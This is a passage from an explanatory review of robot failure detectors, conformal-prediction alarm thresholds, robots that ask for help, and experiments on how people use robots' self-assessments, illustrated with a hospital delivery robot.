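Suppose the pharmacy arm has completed 19 successful runs under similar conditions. Engineers record the highest failure score from each run and set the alarm to sound only when a score exceeds all 19. If the arm then makes another successful run under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. The chance that it is the highest of the 20, and so causes a false alarm, is 1 in 20, or 5%.

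With n successful runs and a limit α on false alarms, engineers sort the runs' peak scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 runs and a 5% limit, that is the 95th. With fewer than 19 runs, no peak is high enough to guarantee 5%. *SAFE* varies the threshold during the run because the scores of successful runs also change over time, but the false-alarm limit still applies to the run as a whole.

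This is a strong result for so little data, but the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that engineers might have collected. A hospital has only one set, whose scores may happen to be unusually low. The chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% is 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 5%, the hospital would have to set the alarm at the highest peak of 59 successful runs.

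The guarantee also does not cover missed failures. If the detector produced random scores, the same procedure would still limit false alarms to 5%, but it would catch only about 5% of failures. Testing on failed runs is necessary to find out how well the score separates failures from successes.

Even with a 5% limit, most alarms can be false if failures are rare, as with the delivery robot's warnings at night. The limit therefore does not mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be right, although *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring failure with "nominal confidence" of 1 − α.

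The argument from ranks depends on the new run being comparable to the earlier ones. If the 19 runs took place at night and the next is in a crowded pharmacy with the sun on the shelf, its peak score may well be higher even if nothing is wrong. *SAFE* set its thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on unfamiliar ones, and false alarms exceeded the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks. If new conditions lowered the scores instead, the alarm would miss failures.

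### How many failures the detectors catch

The detector in *SAFE* did slightly better than its rivals on average. On simulated tasks absent from its training, the better of its two versions had an average ROC-AUC of 78%, against 74% for the best alternative. The real tests used an arm that performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. No method scored above 64% on unfamiliar tasks in these tests. The study suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. Failed and successful runs also overlapped in the plots of the real arm's features.

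The simulator ends a run when the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue until time runs out, so run length alone would reveal every failure. This could have made the results look much better, so the study cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. A hospital testing a detector on its own records should also control for run length, because late deliveries take longer too.

Robots often cope with unfamiliar conditions, so unfamiliarity alone is not a reliable warning of failure. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) changed the camera position, lighting, wording, layout and other conditions in simulated tasks. The policy succeeded in 751 of 1,400 altered runs, so an alarm on every altered run would have been wrong more than half the time. The paper's system first identifies the kind of change, then estimates the risk of failure from the robot's movements and internal features.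 On tasks absent from its training, its ROC-AUC was 85% after 60 actions, in runs of up to 220, compared with 79% without the internal features.

The last column below estimates the share of failures caught, which ROC-AUC does not give directly. The estimate assumes that the scores of successful and failed runs follow bell curves of equal width.

| Test on unfamiliar tasks | ROC-AUC | Failures caught if 10% of successful runs cause an alarm |
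|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 64% at best | About 22% |
| Simulation, average of four benchmarks | 78% | About 42% |
| Simulation with altered scenes, after 60 actions | 85% | About 57% |

The tests used different tasks, so the rows are not a ranking. The first row suggests that a current detector might offer little in a new setting. If a robot succeeds on 85% of its runs, an alarm from such a detector would lower the estimated chance of success to about 72%, while no alarm would raise it only to 87%. A nurse would have some reason to check on the robot after an alarm, but almost no extra reason to leave it alone when there was no alarm.

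Failure detectors become less reliable when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a detector for such changes by including clutter and reworded instructions in the runs used to train it and set its threshold. Their detector outperformed the one from *SAFE* in simulation and on a real arm, on measures including F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right.

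With the policy π0 on the real arm, the detector's F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 after it was improved. But a constant alarm, one that sounds on every run, would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With a related policy, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81 and the constant alarm 0.77. The detectors' scores are averages over nine alarm settings, so a well-chosen setting might do better. Even so, a buyer should ask how a detector compares with a constant alarm.

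Warning time is harder to compare, because the studies measure it differently. In *SAFE*, people marked the moment in each failed simulated run when they thought the robot had failed or needed help, and the detector could sometimes raise the alarm before then. In two examples from the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip. An alarm that late could still call a porter to help, but it wouldn't prevent a bag from being dropped.

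### Robots that ask for help

Some failures begin with an unclear request. If the nurse asks for "the saline" and the shelf holds half-litre and one-litre bags, a perfect grasp may still bring the wrong one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for such cases. It uses a large language model to plan the robot's actions:

1. The language model proposes up to four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
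2. The language model then treats the list as a multiple-choice question and gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, by the same argument about ranks. Suppose engineers know the right answers to 19 earlier requests, and the lowest probability the language model gave any of those answers was 0.2. If the software keeps every option at 0.2 or above, it will keep the right answer to a new, comparable request at least 95% of the time on average. If the model gives the half-litre bag 0.55 and the one-litre bag 0.35, the software keeps both, and the robot asks which to fetch. If the model gives the half-litre bag 0.9, the robot fetches it without asking.

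Ren and colleagues used 400 earlier requests, which took up to four hours to label. They made the threshold strict enough to be 99% sure that the guarantee held for that particular set.

In one experiment, a physical robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences and could ask for help when unsure. The target was success in 75% of trials. The arm succeeded in 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. The guarantee limits the robot's mistakes, not how often it asks for help, so a robot that asked about everything could meet any target.

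In an office kitchen, a mobile robot had the right plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry the plan out. It also assumes that the person answers the robot's questions correctly, so it no longer holds if, for example, a tired nurse taps the wrong bag.

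A worse language model does not necessarily make the robot less reliable, but it can make the robot ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last options on the list, the share of right plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

Later work aims to make the questions rarer and more useful. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes the excess questions to poor confidence scores, which conformal prediction compensates for by keeping too many options. Its robot uses a learned world model to predict the result of each possible plan and describes that result in words, such as "Robot inserts the block into the back right hole". A model that handles both images and language then considers what the user may have left unsaid, such as being left-handed. This matters when all the plans lead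 to the same result, because their agreement can look like certainty even if the user wanted something else. Asking which plan to follow would not help in that case, and the robot may have to learn a new plan.

*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) deals with unclear references to objects. One version of its robot keeps a set of objects that the user might mean and checks them with the user until it finds the right one. Another version plans several steps ahead and weighs what it would learn from a question against a penalty for asking. Designers would have to set that penalty to suit the ward, and it would be high for a nurse with four urgent patients.

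Vision-language-action models rarely produce a list of options that a person could choose from. *INSIGHT* (2025) therefore uses the probabilities of the model's tokens to decide when the robot should call for help. Simple averages of such probabilities did badly in *SAFE*, but *INSIGHT* trains a network on how they change over time. The method worked most reliably when people had labelled individual steps, which takes much more effort than labelling whole runs. Conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline.

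### From stopping the robot to informing the user

Most failure detectors don't send the nurse a message. In *SAFE*, an alarm either aborts the task or calls in a human monitor, who takes control. That can prevent damage, but a nurse three floors away would learn of the problem only when the saline failed to arrive. Messages from the systems that request help are addressed to the user, as is Guyer and Dietterich's contract. The aircraft's labels are meant for a supervisor, but no supervisor has tried them yet.

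The raw score would not help the nurse either, because its meaning can depend on when it appears. In one version of the *SAFE* detector, it is a running total that can grow with every step, so a score of 30 may be normal late in a run and alarming near the start. The nurse needs the probability of a particular result, such as having the right bag on the ward within ten minutes. Engineers could use past runs to convert the score into that probability, much as Guyer and Dietterich correct their forecasts, and then check it against the hospital's own deliveries. Knowing the type of failure would also help, since the nurse could respond from the ward to a message such as "can't tell which bag".

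Users also need to know what the absence of a warning means. In the system designed by Zhu and colleagues, the first stage decides whether the scene is unfamiliar, and the second estimates risk only if it is. They state that the absence of a risk score is not a prediction of success. The first stage missed 39% of changes in the layout of objects, and it checks only the start of the task, so it would not detect a shelf that someone rearranged a minute later. Since users may take a missing score as a sign that the robot will succeed, the screen should read "no risk estimate for this run".

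The hospital would also have to keep the detector up to date. *SAFE* trained separate detectors for two versions of the same policy because their internal features differed. An update to the pharmacy arm's policy could make the old detector's scores meaningless without visible sign. Before turning the alarm back on, engineers would need new runs, including failures, to retrain the detector, and at least 19 more successful runs to set a 5% limit on false alarms.

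## Experiments with people who received the robot's assessment

A hospital might gain nothing from robots that give accurate forecasts and well-timed warnings, because the nurses might ignore them or might have made the same decisions anyway. To find out whether a robot's assessment helps, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare what they do. Few researchers have done this with assessments that the robot itself computes, and most of their participants were online workers supervising a simulated robot.

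### Approving or cancelling a delivery

The largest of these experiments, described by Israelsen and colleagues, used the doughnut truck. Its 255 participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They looked at randomly generated road maps showing where the truck and the motorcycle gang would start and where the truck had to go. For each map, they approved or cancelled the delivery. Depending on their group, participants saw the truck's outcome assessment, its solver quality, both or neither, with the scores translated into words.

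Participants earned money when a delivery they had approved arrived. They lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and a little if they cancelled. These incentives suit a test of appropriate reliance, because people who approve everything or cancel everything do badly. For example, if participants earned 1 point for an arrival, lost 3 for a capture and lost half a point for a cancellation, they would do best to approve only deliveries with more than a 62.5% chance of arriving.

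Participants who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than those in the other groups, but statistical significance doesn't measure how many more deliveries a hospital should expect. The reason two reports were better than one is also unclear. Solver quality helps explain a low forecast, but these participants could not give the planner more time or choose another route, so the explanation was of little use to them. Perhaps the second report made people more willing to act on the first.

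The same group reported slightly more trust in the truck. Israelsen and colleagues consider the small increase a good sign, since the deliveries were difficult and did not warrant a large one. That is reasonable, but the increase would also be small if the reports hardly affected trust. A better test would compare trust on the maps where the truck was likely to arrive with trust on the maps where it wasn't.

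The experiment also had no group that received meaningless reports, so some of the benefit may have come from having any report on the screen, which could have made people stop and think.

### Choosing who drives

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) describes a second online experiment, which did include meaningless reports. In the experiment, 155 people, with an average age of 45, had to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long and 8 wide. They could switch at any time between driving by hand and letting the robot drive, or abort the task. Unexplored parts of the map were dark. Driving into a crater ended the task, whoever was driving. Debris pushed the robot into a neighbouring square only when it was driving itself, so it made sense to take over where there was debris near craters.

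Each person did about eight tasks. In one set of four the robot gave no report, and in the other it began with a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The reported confidence had five levels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got informed reports, which the robot computed from 100 simulations of the task. For the others, the computer picked one of the five statements at random. Some participants also had a robot that drove well, while others had one that moved at random half the time instead of following its policy.

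Participants started each task with 5 points, which counted towards a bonus. They lost a tenth of a point for every move they made by hand, 3 points for aborting and all 5 for failing. If crossing the map took 30 moves, a participant who drove the whole way by hand would lose 3 points. By the same rule as for the nurse, letting the robot drive would then be worthwhile if its chance of success was above 1 − 3/5, or 40%.

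Tasks with informed reports ended in failure significantly less often than tasks with no report. The study reports this effect as moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. But its other figures imply a smaller effect. For this comparison, V is the square root of the chi-square statistic divided by the number of observations, which is √(19.8/904), or about 0.15. By convention, 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. How well the robot drove mattered more, with a V of about 0.36 by the same calculation.

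The test also treated the 904 tasks as independent observations, but a person who is careful on one map is probably careful on the next. The correction for correlated robot runs gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. With eight tasks per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the result is still significant, at about p = 0.003, and it would stay so until the correlation reached about 0.33. The reduction in failures is therefore probably real, though small.

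Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, so fewer failures did not necessarily mean more successes. Conlon and colleagues think the reports may have alerted participants to difficult maps. The scoring probably contributed, since aborting lost participants the same 3 points as driving 30 squares by hand and took no effort. In the hospital, aborting would leave the antibiotic in the pharmacy, which is better than losing it down a stairwell, but someone would still have to deliver it.

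### Reports chosen at random

To see whether people acted on the reports, Conlon and colleagues subtracted the number of moves the participant made from the number the robot made, then divided by the total. If the robot made 24 moves out of 30, the result is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6. Participants let the robot drive significantly more after "fair", "good" or "very good" reports than after "bad" or "very bad" ones, but they still let it drive some of the time after the latter.

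People therefore read the robot's reports and changed what they did, but they tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. Even random reports, which contain no information, influenced who drove.

The study plots the results for random reports but leaves them out of its tests of failures and trust, so those tests don't show whether informed reports led to better results than random ones. The comparison matters because any report that makes people drive more by hand might prevent failures. Suppose half the maps are hard, the robot crosses 95% of easy maps and 30% of hard ones, and a person driving by hand crosses 90% of either kind. If random reports led people to drive a random half of the maps by hand, the success rate would rise from 62.5% to about 76%.

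| Report | Who drives | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The robot, every time | 62.5% |
| Random | The robot on half the maps, easy or hard | About 76% |
| Accurate | The robot on easy maps, the person on hard ones | 92.5% |

In this example, accurate reports raise the success rate by 30 percentage points, but random reports, which contain no information, raise it by nearly half as much. Researchers who compared accurate reports only with no report would attribute the whole gain to the robot's self-knowledge.

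The informed reports may also have been wrong for many of the people who received them. According to the study's description, the 100 simulations used the policy that drove well. If so, participants whose robot made random moves got forecasts for a much better driver, and accurate reports might have helped more than the study found.

### Small changes in trust

After each set of four tasks, participants rated how capable and reliable the robot seemed. Those with the robot that drove well gave ratings about one standard deviation higher than those with the other robot. Based on the published statistics, informed reports raised ratings of capability by only about a tenth of a standard deviation and ratings of reliability by about a twentieth. Neither increase was significant (p = 0.06 and p = 0.25), even in one-tailed tests, which can detect only an increase.

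Even these p-values are too low. The 155 people each completed at most two questionnaires, so they can have given at most 310 ratings on each scale. But the tests had 599 degrees of freedom, which cannot exceed the number of observations. The analysis must have counted each person's rating several times, probably four, either once for each task in the set or once for each question on the scale. If the four were identical copies, the correct p-values would be about 0.22 and 0.37.

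The published summaries are more positive. The study's abstract mentions small increases in self-reported trust. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports better performance, better-informed choices about who should drive, and increased trust. A project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers as products of the same 155-person study, so the 2022 paper does not appear to be independent confirmation. The page also describes participants' trust as calibrated with the robot's capabilities.

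People trusted the better driver more, so in that sense trust matched capability. This does not show that the reports helped, because people could see how well each driver drove. If the gap in trust between the good driver and the bad one were wider with reports than without them, that would be better evidence.

For the same reason, the lack of a significant average gain in trust does not necessarily count against the reports. Accurate reports should raise trust in a good robot and lower it in a bad one, and these changes could cancel out when averaged over both robots. Conlon and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people used the questionnaire to rate the robot's driving rather than how well it judged itself.

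### Requests for help during other work

Unlike a nurse, the online participants had only the robot to attend to. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people, mostly novices, two jobs at once. The participants supervised a real four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, and could help it past an obstacle by marking a point on a map. Meanwhile, they had to keep checking photographs to confirm or reject the robot's object detections.

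Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it followed a fixed rule and sent an alert if it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored no new ground in ten seconds. In the third, a learned policy decided when to ask. This policy had trained on simulated missions to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. The second estimate is similar to s in the nurse's rule for stepping in, where s is the chance that her help would save the delivery.

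| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |
| Rated usefulness of alerts | – | 5.21 | 5.29 |

With the learned policy, the robot explored 19% more ground than with no alerts and 14% more than with the fixed rule. Participants also found the work less demanding than in either of the other sessions. All these differences were significant in tests that compared each person's sessions with one another, rather than treating them as results from different people.

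Trust was slightly higher in the session with the fixed rule, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.33). Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust was higher because the rule's alerts matched signs people could see, such as the robot stopping. Participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful (p = 0.85), so a hospital that chose between the systems by asking staff which alerts they found more useful would miss a considerable difference in performance.

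Participants said that alerts helped most when they were busy with the photographs. This suggests that alerts are more useful to a nurse with other patients than to someone watching the robot. But the study did not measure how accurately people checked the photographs, so the extra ground might have come with less accurate checking.

The lower workload may also have come from having fewer interruptions. A session with 10 or 11 alerts at random moments, like the random reports in the navigation study, would have tested this. Jiang and colleagues did test whether help made a difference in simulation, by replaying 40 situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

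A simpler method might be nearly as good. In the simulations, a standard algorithm called LinUCB, which chooses whether to ask based on the current situation, achieved 77% of the learned policy's gain over the fixed rule when the simulated helper was an expert and 59% when the helper was a novice. The experiment with real people did not test LinUCB.

*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* tested forecasts and updates more like those described earlier. In the experiment, 21 people worked with a real ground robot that predicted its competency before setting out and updated the prediction on the way. The aim was to learn whether these predictions help people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks. The project page promises results but does not give any. Results would be valuable because Conlon and colleagues' earlier test of such updates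 on a real robot had no participants. Israelsen and colleagues nevertheless list that test among the studies with human participants that had similar findings.

### Showing people what a robot cannot do

A robot can also reveal its limits without giving a forecast. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues show people the situations in which a policy treats its choice of action as especially important. For a delivery robot, someone stepping out of a doorway should be a critical state, because carrying on would be far worse than stopping. An empty corridor should not be one, because moving a few centimetres to the left or right makes no difference. If the robot's list of critical states omits the doorway, the nurse learns that the robot may not recognise the danger, which a success rate would not reveal.

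In their user studies, people who saw a policy's critical states could make better-informed decisions about whether to use it and when to take control. Israelsen and colleagues object that the method depends on the robot's own values and policy, which may be wrong or may not cover every critical situation. This is less of a problem if the purpose is to expose such errors, but users must still notice when a critical state, such as a doorway, is missing from the list, which is harder than spotting a strange one that is there.

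Robots can also show their limits through movement. Most robots that can't do a task stop or fail, so a bystander may not know what they were attempting. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes software that finds a motion as close to success as the robot's physical limits allow. For example, a pharmacy arm that can't lift a full crate of saline might grip it and pull upwards. In the paper's user study, these motions helped people understand what the robot was trying to do and why it couldn't.

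People who saw the motions also thought better of the robot and were more willing to work with it again. This is welcome if they now give it lighter crates. But the robot is no stronger than before, and someone who just likes it more may give it another job it can't do. The motions also help only people who are watching, such as a pharmacist beside the arm, but not a nurse upstairs.

The robot in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) explains its difficulties in words. In one demonstration, the experimenters jammed its gripper with a small piece of plastic without telling it. The robot records how often each action succeeds in different circumstances. If its recent failures resemble those from an earlier jam, it infers that the gripper has jammed again. It can then tell its human partner, refuse an instruction that is certain to fail, or suggest another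 way of doing the job.

The same records let it estimate the chance that a whole plan will succeed, by multiplying the success rates of the steps. A plan with four steps that each succeed 95% of the time has about an 81% chance of success. This assumes the steps are independent, which Thierauf and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

In an online study, people preferred this robot to robots that lacked these abilities. Preference matters if hospital staff would otherwise refuse to use a robot, but it isn't evidence that people will rely on the robot appropriately. A nurse may like a robot that explains itself and still send it out at the wrong time.

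### Following a robot that has already failed

People who learn about a robot's limits may not take them into account, though all these methods assume they will. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, in a staged emergency with smoke in the building and an alarm sounding, the robot indicated a way out, and all 26 followed it.

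Even with so small a group, if all 13 people who had just seen the robot fail still followed it, then with 95% confidence at least 79% of similar people would do the same. In further trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. These participants had watched the robot fail, which is better evidence of unreliability than a percentage on a screen. The laboratory setting may have exaggerated the effect, because participants in an experiment can reasonably assume that they will be kept safe.

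People's behaviour can also differ from the trust they report. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had people spend time with a home robot that either worked properly or made mistakes. The mistakes lowered people's ratings of its reliability and trustworthiness, but had little effect on whether they complied with its unusual requests. Whether they could undo the result mattered more. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, performance changed while trust ratings stayed about the same. In the navigation study, the reports changed who drove but had no detectable effect on trust. In all three studies, a questionnaire alone would have given the wrong impression of people's behaviour.

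An older experiment found that people can also lose trust in a machine too easily. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had been told why it might make them. Students who were told why trusted and relied on the aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

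This is a problem for any robot that explains its failures. Suppose the hospital robot is late on Sunday and its screen gives crowded lifts as the reason. The explanation helps if the nurse then checks the visiting hours before sending the robot again. But it could make the delay seem excusable, so that the nurse sends the robot the next Sunday without checking. In the investment experiment, too, reading about a proof made people feel better informed.

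The students and the people in the smoke responded to failure in opposite ways, perhaps because their circumstances differed. The students were in no danger and could use their own eyes instead of the aid. The people in the smoke had to decide quickly, and the robot appeared able to lead them out. A nurse with time to spare may give up on the robot after one late delivery, as the students did with their aid, but when four patients need urgent care, the same nurse may send the robot regardless of what its screen shows.

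### Homes, months and rare failures

All participants in the navigation study were trained. They read what each report meant, took a quiz and practised with a robot that drove well. Jiang and colleagues' participants also had a training session. But someone who buys a robot for an elderly parent may not read the manual, and visitors to the home will know even less. Participants in the navigation study learned that "fair confidence" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, but an untrained user could easily take it to mean that the robot will probably be all right.

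The studies were also very short. A nurse who orders nine deliveries a day would complete more tasks on the first day than a participant in the navigation study did in the whole study. People who received random reports had only four tasks to discover that the reports were worthless, so they were not foolish to follow them. Over several months, they might have learned to ignore the reports.

Learning from experience can be slow, however. If a robot forecasts a 98% chance of arriving on time but does so on only 90% of its runs, there is still a 35% chance that its first ten runs will all be on time. Long use could also make people worse at responding to good warnings, if false alarms lead them to stop looking. An experiment with ten-minute sessions can't show which of these effects would be stronger.

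Rare, severe failures are even harder to study. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in the navigation study's 1,237 tasks is about 1.2%. Experimenters can stage a failure, as Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency, but people who see a failure in a short session may expect another and stay alert. In a hospital, a nurse who has seen 2,000 uneventful robot deliveries may instead dismiss the first warning that matters. An experiment to test this properly would have to begin with those 2,000 deliveries, which would take more than three months at 20 a day.
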